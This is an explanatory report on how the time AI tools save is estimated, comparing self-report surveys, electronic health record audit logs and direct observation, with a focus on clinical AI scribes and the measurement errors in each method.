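# Self-reported and logged time savings as evidence that AI makes people more productive

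## What "time saved by AI" means and three ways to measure it

The time an AI tool saves is the time a piece of work would have taken without the tool, minus the time it took with it. Hospitals, software firms and AI developers estimate this mostly by asking users. Some also calculate it from computer logs, and a few have an observer time the work with a stopwatch. These methods often give different results. The differences are best documented in medicine, because the software in which doctors write their notes keeps a time-stamped record of their actions, and hospitals survey the same doctors about their AI tools.

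*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2026) studied 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who had adopted an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Of the 252 who answered a survey, 86.5% said the scribe reduced their documentation time. Average logged documentation time also fell, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour of clinic. But there was no statistically significant association between the savings physicians reported and the savings recorded in their logs.

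### The half of the sum that nobody observes

For a person *i* and a given piece of work, the definition is a subtraction:

time saved for *i* = T*ᵢ*(without AI) − T*ᵢ*(with AI)

A negative result means that the tool made the work take longer. Both terms refer to the same person doing the same work in the same circumstances, which makes the difference hard to measure. If a doctor writes up a consultation with an AI scribe, anyone with a clock can time it. But the time the same note would have taken by hand is a counterfactual, something that would have happened under other conditions but did not. Having the doctor write the note again by hand would not measure it, because the doctor now knows what to put in the note.

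Researchers therefore use a stand-in for the missing term. Adler-Milstein and colleagues used each physician's own past. They averaged the 12 weeks before the scribe arrived, skipped four weeks while the physician got used to it, and averaged the next 12. This works if nothing else about the physician's clinic changed in between. Another stand-in is a group of colleagues who did not adopt the tool. The analyst subtracts the colleagues' change from the adopters' change, a method called difference-in-differences. Rotenstein and colleagues used it on 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes, according to the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. This method is weaker when clinicians choose whether to adopt, as they did here, because the adopters' results might have changed differently from their colleagues' even without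 the tool.

A randomised trial decides by chance who gets the tool, or which tasks allow it. The average difference in time between the two groups then estimates the average time saved. It does not give the saving for any one person, because each piece of work is timed either with the tool or without it, not both. The estimate also does not cover people and tasks that never enter the trial. When METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, followed up its trial of AI coding tools, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026).

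The effect that such trials look for is often called "uplift", meaning the improvement in a person's or group's performance that access to an AI system causes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several incompatible uses of the term. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute has used the word for help that AI might give to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative. That implication is unhelpful in a timing study, where whether AI saves any time may be in dispute.

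The time saved also depends on which tasks are counted. People with a fast new tool take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon that would have taken a week by hand, even though it hardly matters to the project. The saving is therefore much larger when counted over the tasks people do with AI than over the tasks they would have done anyway. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and the value of the work separately in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median reported gain was 3x in speed and between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on the wording. This is less of a problem for clinical notes, since a visit needs a note with or without a digital scribe. But *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) found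 that notes got longer with the tools, so the work being compared was not quite the same.

### The record system and the two AI tools

An electronic health record, or EHR, is the software in which clinicians read charts, write notes, place orders and answer messages. Kanaparthy and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians spend up to two hours in the EHR for every hour of direct patient care, with some of that EHR time falling outside clinic hours. Much of it is due to billing rules and legal requirements. The EHR also logs each user's actions automatically, which makes it useful for measuring time.

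An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and turns it into a draft note. It does more than dictation software, which only transcribes the note as the clinician speaks it. A scribe has to select what belongs in the record from a rambling conversation, and it can leave things out, attribute a remark to the wrong person or include made-up details. The clinician therefore has to read, correct and sign the draft. At San Francisco the physician asked everyone in the room for consent, started the recording on a smartphone, and found the draft in the EHR soon after the visit. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of scribes, describes some products that are standalone applications, from which the clinician has to move the text into the EHR by hand. The net saving is the old writing time minus the time spent reading, correcting and moving the draft.

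Draft-reply tools do something similar for the inbox. When patients write to their clinicians through an online portal to ask about a test result or a prescription, the tool drafts an answer for the clinician to send, edit or discard. If the clinician discards the draft, reading it has only added time. The possible saving per message is also small, since many replies are only a few sentences long.

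### Asking, logging and watching

Surveys are the cheapest of the three methods. Hospitals ask clinicians whether the tool changed the time they spend, or by how much. The San Francisco survey asked "How does the AI scribe tool impact the time you spend on documentation?" and offered five answers, from "significantly increases time" to "significantly decreases time". Other people volunteer a figure, such as the physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase, Schoenbaum and colleagues, 2025) who put the saving at "15 min a day". Anyone who gives such an answer has estimated how long the work takes now, imagined how long it would take without the tool, and reported the difference. Only a survey gives a direct figure for the time the work would take without the tool, and that figure is a guess. Adler-Milstein and colleagues note that a scribe also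 spares the physician the effort of remembering what happened in the visit, which could feel like saved time even if the minutes have not changed.

Audit logs are the EHR's automatic record of who did what and when. They list events, such as opening a chart or typing in a note, and analysts need a rule to convert these events into minutes of active use, because a clinician may be thinking or at lunch during a gap between two clicks. Analysts can compute active-use time for thousands of clinicians over months without interrupting them, and can separate time in notes from time on orders or messages. The logs don't capture work done outside the EHR. They also record only what happened, so analysts still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

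In direct observation, which researchers call a time-motion study, someone sits in the clinic and times each activity as it happens. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, a policy article, describes one in Singapore in which observers measured documentation time, consultation length and eye contact between clinician and patient during routine outpatient consultations. An observer can see a doctor write on paper or edit a draft on a phone. The method is expensive, so samples tend to be small. People may also work differently when someone is watching, and observers miss the notes that doctors write at home in the evening.

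### Three questions about agreement

When survey and log results differ, there are three questions to answer, and their answers can differ. People tend to treat them as one question by simply calling self-reports "inaccurate."

*Is the average report too high?* Answering this requires comparing the mean reported saving with the mean true saving. In METR's early-2025 trial, for example, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. The comparison needs reports in minutes or percentages, so a survey like San Francisco's, with answers such as "somewhat decreases time," cannot show how far off the average is.

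*Do the people who report more actually save more?* This question is about ranking, which can be right even when the average is wrong. If every doctor added exactly 20 minutes to the true saving, the average would be 20 minutes too high but the ranking would be perfect, and a hospital that knew about the error could subtract it. The average can also be right when the reports are useless for deciding who should keep a licence, as when every doctor reports saving 10 minutes but the true savings range evenly from 0 to 20. Adler-Milstein and colleagues tested this kind of agreement because a hospital that wants to pay for scribes with extra appointments has to find time for them. It can ask the doctors who feel relieved to see more patients if they are also the ones who saved time, but if they are different doctors, the extra patients could cancel the relief.

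One test of a self-report is whether it has the right sign, meaning that the person is right about having saved or lost time. Someone who reports saving half an hour but saves five minutes passes this test, while someone who reports saving five minutes but loses two fails it, even though the second error is much smaller. The right sign may be enough to justify keeping a cheap tool switched on, but not to plan staffing. It has to be checked for each person, since a group can save time on average while some of its members lose it. Only 10 of the 252 physicians in the San Francisco survey said that the scribe had increased their documentation time.

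All three questions are about the true saving, which no study has. Studies use a logged or observed saving instead, which introduces its own errors.

### One doctor, three numbers

A hypothetical doctor spends 60 minutes a day on notes without AI and 50 minutes with an AI scribe. The doctor spends 4 of those 50 minutes correcting drafts in the scribe, a standalone app, before the text reaches the EHR. When asked, the doctor says the scribe saves 30 minutes a day.

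| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 60 min | 50 min | 10 min |
| EHR log | 60 min | 46 min | 14 min |
| Doctor's report | – | – | 30 min |

Both the doctor's estimate and the log are wrong. The doctor misjudged the saving, perhaps because the work feels lighter or because the doctor is comparing it with the worst evenings of last winter. Every minute in the log is correct, but the scribe moved 4 minutes of work into an app that the EHR does not record, so those minutes look like a saving. To correct the log, someone would have to add the app's own usage data or watch the doctor work. More careful recall or a better rule for gaps between clicks would not fix it.

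A researcher who treats the log as the truth will conclude that the doctor exaggerated the saving by 16 minutes, when the correct figure is 20. A clumsier app could make the log's error larger. If the notes took 64 minutes with the scribe, 14 of them in the app, the log would show 50 minutes and a saving of 10, even though the doctor was losing 4 minutes a day.

Claims about software and research usually use multipliers, which are the time without AI divided by the time with it. In the table's example, the true multiplier is 60/50, or 1.2x, and the multiplier from the log is 60/46, or about 1.3x. Saving 30 minutes out of 60 would be 2x.

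### Why evaluators of advanced AI care

An error of that size matters more when the work is AI research itself, because estimates of how much AI speeds it up feed into AI companies' safety decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, ties one threshold to a doubling of the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities, and specifies that this is different from its researchers' productivity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For AI self-improvement, that threshold is an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Judging whether a model has reached either threshold requires estimating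 how fast the work would go without the AI, and a common way to do this is to ask staff. When Anthropic asked its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, their answers averaged about 4x, while the company put the effect on overall progress below 2x. METR, in findings printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1, suspected that the staff's figures were too high. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's own study of Anthropic that autumn still used employee surveys and about 15 interviews, along with data on model performance, computing power and staffing.

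## Asking people how long they work and how much time AI saves

Surveys about AI and working time rely on a few standard questions, some much harder to answer than others. The easiest is a rating on a five-point scale, like the one the San Francisco physicians used for their scribe in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* uses a similar scale for Claude, with separate ratings for tasks such as debugging, testing and writing documentation. People can answer without remembering any durations, because they need only a sense of whether the tool has shortened the work and whether the change feels large. Two people who saved the same amount of time may therefore choose different answers, one a "slight decrease" and the other a "significant decrease". The Anthropic form also explains that the leftmost columns mean "less time spent, i.e.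 more productive", so respondents can see which answer is flattering.

A before-and-after survey asks for two levels, such as weekly hours of EHR work at home before the scribe arrived and weekly hours now, and the researcher subtracts one from the other. Respondents have to remember both levels but don't have to imagine anything. If the hospital runs only one survey, after the tool has arrived, the "before" answer describes a period months ago, and people forget their working hours much faster than that. In *Assessing Physicians' Recall Bias of Work Hours With a Mobile App*, Wang and Lin (2021) interviewed 18 doctors in Taiwan about each day of the previous two weeks. The doctors could not give precise hours for 16% of the days in the more recent week and 38.6% of the days in the earlier week.

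Some surveys offer bands of time instead of asking for a number. These questions are quicker to answer, but people often choose the wrong band. In *Likes and impulsivity*, a study of smartphone use, 12% of participants picked the band that contained their actual screen time, while 71% picked one that was too high. Wide bands also hide changes. If a band runs from 21 to 50 minutes per patient, a doctor who goes from 45 minutes to 25 will pick the same band both times.

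A question about time saved asks people to imagine working without AI. In the survey behind the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming reminded people how many hours they had worked last week, then asked how many more hours the same work would have taken without generative AI. The reminder gives respondents their actual hours, but to estimate the extra hours they have to picture doing every AI-assisted task without AI. The reported savings came to 1.4% of all work hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming also estimate that AI assists between 1% and 5% of work hours, so each assisted hour would have to save between 17 and 84 minutes on average, a range too wide to be much of a check on the answers.

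METR asked technical workers how many times faster AI made them. To answer, a respondent has to imagine the same week without AI, then divide the time it would have taken by the time it actually took. A respondent who gives one figure for a whole job also has to weight the tasks properly. Suppose two tasks would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts one of them to 1 hour and does nothing for the other. The simple average of the two speed-ups, 10x and 1x, is 5.5x. But the total time has fallen from 20 hours to 11, which is a speed-up of only 1.8x.

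### How well clinicians recall their EHR time

When no AI is involved, people don't have to imagine how long the work would have taken without it, so comparing their reported hours with logged hours comes closer to testing memory alone. Tajirian, Stergiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, made this comparison at a large mental health hospital in Toronto. They surveyed 176 physicians and 32 trainees in May and June 2019 and extracted the electronic health record logs for the same two months.

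| Median | Reported | Logged |
|---|---|---|
| EHR time per patient | 30 min | 16.4 min |
| After-hours EHR time per month | 8 h | 2.37 h |
| Patients seen per month | 80 | 60 |

The reports were too high by 13.6 minutes per patient and by 5.63 hours of after-hours work a month. The survey asked about a week, and the researchers converted the answers to months. Per week, respondents reported roughly two hours of after-hours work, while the logs recorded a little over half an hour.

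The respondents also overestimated how many patients they saw, and the errors compound. A manager who multiplied the reported medians would get 40 hours of EHR work a month, compared with about 16 from the logged medians.

The survey was anonymous. Tajirian and colleagues knew who had responded but not which answers each person gave, so they could compare only the group's medians. Their data cannot show whether the physicians who reported the most EHR time were the ones who spent the most. Part of the gap between reported and logged time may not be exaggeration. The logs left out time when a physician was logged in but inactive (the next section explains how much such rules matter), and the researchers suggest that some respondents counted email and other digital tasks as EHR time. No one observed the physicians at work to check this. Physicians with symptoms of burnout did not report significantly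 different EHR times from the rest, which suggests that distress does not explain the high reports.

*Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool* (DiAngi, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) found a similar gap at Stanford Children's Health. Before a training course, clinicians reported two to three times as much EHR time outside clinic as the logs showed. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. The log rule ended the clinic day one hour after the last visit, so a doctor who stayed 50 minutes to finish notes might well have reported 50 minutes outside clinic when the log showed none. On the other hand, the system at most sites timed out only after 30 minutes of inactivity, which would have inflated the logged time. DiAngi and colleagues leave open whether the clinicians over-reported or the algorithm under-measured.

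They also give a correlation of 0.99 between reported and logged time, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line. If that held for individual clinicians, self-reports would be nearly as good as logs, because a hospital could divide each clinician's reported time by 2.5 to estimate the logged time.

The correlation of 0.99 very probably does not hold for individuals. The article's text does not say whether it was calculated across clinicians or across the averages of groups who gave the same answer, but two details suggest groups. The survey used five-point answer scales, and logged time varied so much between clinicians that its standard deviation was about twice its mean. Correlations for individual recall are much lower elsewhere. For computer use, the studies in *Validated assessment tools for screen media use*, a systematic review, report correlations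 between 0.29 and 0.51.

Averaging within answer groups can produce a correlation this high from quite poor individual reports. *Wired to be connected?*, another smartphone study, gives the Facebook time that phones recorded for people in each answer band:

| Reported per day | People | Average recorded | Range recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 min | 5 | 13 min | 6–31 min |
| 10–20 min | 16 | 24 min | 5–66 min |
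| 20–40 min | 5 | 41 min | 16–63 min |
| 40–60 min | 5 | 54 min | 17–105 min |

The averages rise steadily, and their correlation with the midpoints of the bands is 0.98. But someone who spent 25 minutes a day on Facebook could have been in any of the four bands, and the published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about 0.57 across the 31 individuals. So the Stanford figure is decent evidence that clinicians who report a lot of after-hours work do more of it as a group, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

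### Trainees who report too few hours

Doctors in training, by contrast, have a reason to under-report their hours. US accreditation rules limit those hours, and a programme that breaks the limits can lose its accreditation. Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations*, compared the shifts trainees entered themselves with shifts worked out from electronic health record logs at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. A violation was a shift over the limit (16 hours for first-year trainees, 28 for senior ones) or too short a rest afterwards. The logs showed more violations than the trainees reported in 36.8% of the 603 four-week blocks, and fewer in 17.9%. Buum, Duran-Nelson and Menk (2013), in *Duty-hours monitoring revisited*, used time stamps from parking cards and also found more violations than trainees had reported.

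A small error in reported hours can look large when measured by the number of violations. In Philadelphia the median overlong shift ran 36 minutes past the limit, so a trainee who entered the scheduled finishing time could report nearly the right shift length and still leave a violation unrecorded. Dziorny and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Shine and colleagues, in which trainees in an intensive care unit reported 7.3% *more* hours than the logs showed.

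*Automating Measurement of Trainee Work Hours* found that the hours reported by 203 trainees in San Francisco broadly agreed with estimates from logs, though the average absolute difference was 1.38 hours a day. Trainees often reported much the same hours every day, while the logged hours varied with their schedules. People who answer this way are reporting what they think of as a normal day. If a new tool saves them 20 minutes, their answers will not show it until their idea of a normal day changes.

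The doctors in Taiwan also under-reported their hours. They recalled working 57.3 hours the previous week, while a phone app that used GPS to detect when they were at the hospital recorded 65.6. Some of that gap comes from the app, which counts all time at the hospital as work. The doctors also gave their scheduled starting times even when they had arrived a few minutes early. Wang and Lin still found correlations of 0.86 to 0.88 between reported and recorded hours, so the doctors' reports were a good guide to who worked longest, despite the gap.

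It's hard to explain all these results in one way, but respondents often err in the direction that suits their interests. In Toronto, where the reports were too high, seven in ten respondents said the EHR always or almost always contributed to their symptoms of burnout. In Philadelphia, honest reporting could get the training programme into trouble. A doctor who wants the hospital to keep paying for an AI scribe also has a reason to report a large time saving.

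### What time diaries show about recall

Labour economists have studied the same problem for decades, mostly with time diaries. An interviewer takes the respondent through the previous day's activities in order, and the times must add up to 24 hours. A diary is still a self-report, and people sometimes fill a gap in memory with what they usually do. But completing one is much easier than answering "How many hours do you work?" *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) points out that this question requires people to decide what counts as work, remember every episode of it, and add up the lengths, all in a few seconds. When surveys ask people to estimate the time they spend on nearly everything they do, the answers add up to considerably more than the 168 hours in a week.

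Robinson and colleagues concluded that workers overestimate their hours by 5% to 10% compared with their diaries, but their main table contains errors. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, used the table's averages to calculate the share of men in each sample, and one share came out negative. They then redid the analysis with the same US government surveys and found that how much people misreported their hours, and even whether they overstated or understated them, depended on the question asked.

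When the American Time Use Survey asked people how many hours they *usually* worked, their answers were 3.7 hours a week, or about 10%, higher than the diaries. The government's main labour force survey asked first about usual hours, then whether the person had taken time off or worked extra last week, and only then how many hours they had *actually* worked that week. Those answers were 0.9 hours lower than diaries from the same weeks of the month. Frazis and Stewart think this sequence removes much of the bias because it starts from a familiar number and then makes people think about a particular week.

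Two of their other findings are a problem for before-and-after surveys. People answering the labour force survey for the first time report 1.1 more hours a week than people answering for the eighth time. A hospital that surveys the same doctors before and after buying a scribe could therefore record a small fall just because the doctors have had practice at answering. Also, the people who report the longest hours overestimate the most, but this doesn't show that people who *work* the longest hours do so, because anyone who exaggerates is more likely to end up in the top group. If a hospital gives its first scribes to the doctors who report the most evening work, some of them will be there because they temporarily exaggerated, and their next answers will probably be lower even if the scribe saves no time.

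The errors are far larger for housework. Robinson and colleagues describe a US study that collected estimates and diaries from the same people. Men estimated 23 hours a week and recorded 10 in their diaries, while women estimated 32 and recorded 17. Counting chores done alongside something else narrowed the gap by only two or three hours. Asking about yesterday rather than last week did not make the estimates more accurate, even though the diary covered that same day.

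Clinical documentation is arguably more like housework than a working week, because it comes in short spells between other tasks, often at home, with no fixed start or finish. That would explain why people estimate their weekly hours to within about 10%, while the Toronto clinicians overestimated their EHR time by a factor of 1.8 per patient and 3.4 after hours.

### When exaggeration cancels out

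People who overstate how long they work do not always overstate how much time they save. Suppose a doctor spends 2.0 hours a week on the EHR after clinic, and a new tool cuts this to 1.8. The table shows what a before-and-after survey would record if the doctor misreports in different ways.

| | Before | After | Hours saved | Percentage saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
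| Reports 2.5 times the truth both times | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Adds 3 hours both times | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Reports 2.5 times the truth, then 2.0 times | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 28% |

If the doctor overstates the hours by the same factor both times, the factor cancels out of the percentage saved, but the number of hours saved is too high. If the doctor adds the same number of hours both times, the number of hours saved is correct, but the percentage is too low. A single survey can't show which error occurred, because the doctor reports 5.0 hours in either case.

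The last row is more worrying, because here the exaggeration itself changes. Write *k*₁ for the factor before the tool and *k*₂ for the factor after it. Then

reported after ÷ reported before = (*k*₂ ÷ *k*₁) × (true after ÷ true before)

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the doctor reports a saving of 28% when the true saving is 10%. A true speed-up of 1.11x becomes 1.39x. With no true saving, the doctor would still report 20%. The error can also go the other way. If the tool is irritating and the factor rises from 2.5 to 3.0, the doctor reports 5.4 hours after the change, which is more than before, even though the work takes less time.

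A tool that makes work feel lighter could plausibly lower the exaggeration factor, and relief is one of the main things clinicians report about AI scribes. Log data from before the tool arrived would give only *k*₁, the factor at that time. A hospital that kept dividing reported times by *k*₁ would count the drop in exaggeration as time saved.

The Stanford training course may be an example of this without any AI. After the course, clinicians felt more in control of their EHR workload, and the average time they reported working outside clinic fell 18%, from 5.0 to 4.1 hours a week. Logged hours outside clinic per scheduled clinic hour fell only about 5%, from 0.39 to 0.37. If clinicians overstated their hours by a factor of 2.5 before the course and about 2.2 after it, that would account for the difference. Chance could also account for it, since neither fall met the significance threshold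 that DiAngi and colleagues had set. The study also had no control group.

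## Computing working time from electronic health record logs

Analysts who turn an EHR log into a figure such as minutes of documentation per clinic hour must decide which gaps between events count as work, which activity each event belongs to, when the working day ends and what to divide the total by. Studies make these decisions differently, and each decision can change how much time an AI tool seems to save.

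### Which gaps count as work

US law requires audit logs so that hospitals can check who has looked at a patient's record. In Epic, one of the largest EHR systems, each click that displays or changes patient data creates an entry with the action, the time, the patient and the user, according to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*. The entry shows when a doctor opened a test result, but not how long the doctor spent reading it.

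Suppose a log shows actions at 0, 3, 7, 40, 44 and 200 seconds, the last of them the log-off. The gaps are 3, 4, 33, 4 and 156 seconds. The doctor may have spent the 156 seconds reading a long letter from another hospital or talking to a nurse in the corridor, and the log would be the same either way. Vendors and researchers deal with such gaps in several ways:

| Rule | Calculation | Working time |
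|---|---|---|
| Cap each gap at 5 seconds | 3 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 5 | 21 s |
| Count gaps under 45 seconds, ignore longer ones | 3 + 4 + 33 + 4 | 44 s |
| Cap each gap at 60 seconds | 3 + 4 + 33 + 4 + 60 | 104 s |
| Count every clock minute that contains an action | 2 × 60 | 120 s |
| Count everything until log-off | 200 | 200 s |

The total also depends on whether analysts cap gaps longer than the threshold or drop them. Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, used a one-minute threshold and dropped longer gaps, which would give 44 seconds here. A study of intensive care clinicians, described below, used the same threshold but capped longer gaps at one minute, which would give 104 seconds.

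### The vendors' rules

Most hospitals use figures computed by the EHR vendor instead of processing raw logs themselves, and vendors have their own rules for computing them. Epic's reporting platform, Signal, counts time as active while the user is typing or using the mouse, and stops after 5 seconds without either, according to *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024).

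Cerner, another large vendor, counts time as active if logged events are less than 45 seconds apart, or if the user makes more than 15 keystrokes, 3 mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement in a minute. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022), a review of 102 log studies, reports these figures. It originally left out the 45-second test, which a 2022 correction added. If a doctor reads a letter for 40 seconds without touching the mouse or keyboard, Epic's rule counts 5 seconds of working time and Cerner's could count all 40.

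Researchers working from raw logs have used thresholds from 30 seconds to 5 minutes. Of the 58 studies in the review that measured active-use time, only 34 gave a definition or cited a paper that did.

A 5-second threshold also has a different effect on a raw audit log. Typing a paragraph produces a steady stream of keystrokes, so Epic keeps counting the time, but it may add very few entries to the audit log. Magon, Helkey and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data*, compared 53.7 million raw log entries from 242 primary care physicians with Signal's figures for the same physicians. To reproduce those figures from the raw entries, they needed thresholds between 90 and 360 seconds, depending on the activity. A study using Signal with a 5-second threshold may therefore report similar totals to one using raw entries with a 5-minute threshold. The conversion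 makes the two kinds of figure comparable, but it doesn't show that either matches the time the physicians worked.

### Sorting the minutes into activities

A doctor who opens a patient's blood results may be answering a message, preparing for a visit or writing a note. Vendors generally classify time by screen, so only time on the inbox screens counts as inbox time. Some researchers instead count all the time between opening a message and replying to it. Rule and colleagues found that 16 of the 37 studies that timed specific activities explained how they assigned actions to those activities.

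When a doctor uses an AI scribe, logged time in notes can fall by more than the work of producing them, because checking a draft can take the doctor to other screens. A doctor who opens the medication list to check a dose in the draft is still working on the note, but those seconds will probably count as chart review.

Total EHR time is a useful cross-check because it does not depend on how activity is sorted into categories. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) reported both documentation time and total EHR time for emergency physicians, using Epic's 5-second rule. Scribe use was associated with 72.6 seconds less documentation time per visit during the shift, but only 56.6 seconds less total EHR time. Documentation after the shift rose by 9.1 seconds, which could explain more than half of the difference. The rest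 may be work that moved to other screens, or chance, since the margins of error overlap.

### When after-hours work begins

Some definitions of after-hours work use fixed times and others use the clinician's schedule. Rule and colleagues counted seven different fixed windows across 22 studies. Epic alone offers several measures, including "pajama time", which covers 5:30 p.m. to 7 a.m. on weekdays and all weekend, outside scheduled appointments. This includes finishing notes at a clinic desk at 6 p.m. as well as working at home. Henreid and colleagues used the same name for any EHR use in the 48 hours after an emergency physician's shift, or until the next shift if that came sooner.

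The same saving can look large or disappear, depending on the definition. Suppose a doctor's last appointment on a weekday ends at 4 p.m., and the doctor then works in the EHR without a break until 6:30, or until 6:00 with an AI tool.

| After-hours measure | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, time outside scheduled hours (starts 30 minutes after last appointment) | 120 min | 90 min | −25% |
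| Epic, pajama time (starts 5:30 p.m.) | 60 min | 30 min | −50% |
| Cerner, after hours (starts 6 p.m.) | 30 min | 0 min | −100% |
| Epic, 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 0 min | 0 min | none |

In *Characterizing physician EHR use with vendor derived data*, Melnick, Ong and colleagues (2021) compared a health system that used Epic with one that used Cerner. Work outside scheduled hours differed strikingly between the two, and they concluded that the difference probably came from the definitions and the scheduling data.

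It may also affect the Toronto survey in the previous section, where physicians reported far more after-hours EHR work than the logs showed. A later study at the same hospital, *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases*, notes that the vendor had fixed the after-hours window at 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. If the survey's log data used that window, a physician who stayed until 5:45 p.m. to finish notes would have had no after-hours time in the log. Part of the apparent exaggeration could then come from physicians counting after-hours work from an earlier time than the log did.

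### Scaling by scheduled hours

A doctor who sees patients two days a week will usually have less EHR time than one who sees them five days a week, so analysts divide by some measure of workload. The studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed most often divided by days, followed by appointments and patients. A set of measures that Sinsky and colleagues proposed in 2020 instead scales everything to eight hours of scheduled patient time, roughly a full day of clinic:

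EHR time per 8 scheduled hours = (total EHR hours ÷ scheduled patient hours) × 8

The same formula applies to time in notes, inbox time and work outside scheduled hours. The 573 physicians in the study by Melnick and colleagues spent a median of 5.23 hours in the EHR per 8 scheduled hours, including 1.73 hours on notes and 0.67 on the inbox. On the same scale, documentation time in the San Francisco scribe study fell from about 3.0 to 2.3 hours.

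Holmgren and colleagues found a mean of 5.8 hours at the computer across 200,081 US physicians, but only 3.4 of those hours fell within an 8-hour clinic day. Another 1.2 came before or after clinic, and 1.3 on days with no appointments (the parts add up to 5.9 because of rounding).

Scaling can also produce a saving where there is none. Suppose a doctor has 20 scheduled hours a week and spends 15 hours in the EHR, 10 of them on visits and 5 on work that does not depend on the number of visits. Scaled to 8 scheduled hours, the EHR time is 15 ÷ 20 × 8, or 6.0 hours. The clinic then adds 4 scheduled hours. EHR work on visits rises proportionally, from 10 hours to 12, and the total rises to 17. The scaled figure falls to 17 ÷ 24 × 8, or about 5.7 hours, even though the doctor spends two more hours a week in the EHR and no less on any visit. A hospital that introduced a scribe and added appointments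 at the same time could mistake this fall for an effect of the scribe. Melnick and colleagues found that physicians with more scheduled hours had slightly less EHR time per scheduled hour, though they compared different physicians rather than following the same ones as their hours changed.

### How silent reading could inflate the saving

AI scribes and draft-reply tools replace some writing with reading, and inactivity rules count the two differently. In a hypothetical example, a doctor takes 240 seconds to type a note, and the log counts all of it. With AI, the doctor spends 60 seconds editing, which the log also counts in full, and 120 seconds reading the draft in four 30-second stretches without touching the mouse or keyboard. The true saving is 240 − 180 = 60 seconds. Under a 5-second rule, however, each stretch of reading counts as only 5 seconds, so the log records 80 seconds of work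 and the logged saving is 240 − 80 = 160 seconds.

| How the analyst counts reading | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 240 s | 180 s | 60 s |
| Cap each gap at 5 seconds | 240 s | 80 s | 160 s |
| Cap each gap at 15 seconds | 240 s | 120 s | 120 s |
| Count gaps under 45 seconds | 240 s | 180 s | 60 s |

The 5-second rule turns a 1.3x speed-up into a 3x one. But a longer threshold is not always safer. If the doctor read the whole draft in one 120-second stretch, the 45-second rule would exclude all of that time and show a saving of 180 seconds.

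The size of the error depends on how much work goes uncounted in each condition:

logged saving − true saving = uncounted time with AI − uncounted time without AI

In the example, the error is 100 − 0 = 100 seconds. It would be zero if the same amount of work went uncounted both times. It would be negative, and the log would *understate* the saving, if the doctor used to stop and think for long periods while writing and the scribe removed those pauses. The example assumes that the doctor doesn't touch the mouse or keyboard while reading the draft. Scrolling would keep Epic's clock running, and the error could be much smaller.

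The evidence on whether this happens in practice is indirect. Rule and colleagues found 17 articles arguing that log measures may undercount EHR use, for instance during chart review, when people read without clicking. In a summary of ten studies on the physicians' website KevinMD, Gogineni, Kahn and Maya give daily EHR times of 3.5 to 6 hours from observation, log files and web tracking, but only 1.5 to 2.1 hours from the two studies that stopped counting after five idle seconds. They attribute the lower figures to this cutoff, but the ten studies covered different doctors in different clinics, so the cutoff may not fully explain the difference.

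None of this shows how much silent reading a scribe adds or how much silent thinking it removes. *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision* describes the data on inactivity between log entries as insufficient. That study trained software to find active time in screen recordings. The software was less accurate for note entry than for reviewing results, because less changes on the screen during note entry. Even with a recording, it can be hard to tell whether someone is reading a note or looking away.

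A researcher with raw logs can test for the problem by repeating the analysis with several thresholds. If the saving shrinks as the threshold gets longer, as it does in the table, uncounted reading is a likely reason. Researchers who have only vendor figures based on a fixed 5-second rule cannot run this test.

### Checking logs against screens and observers

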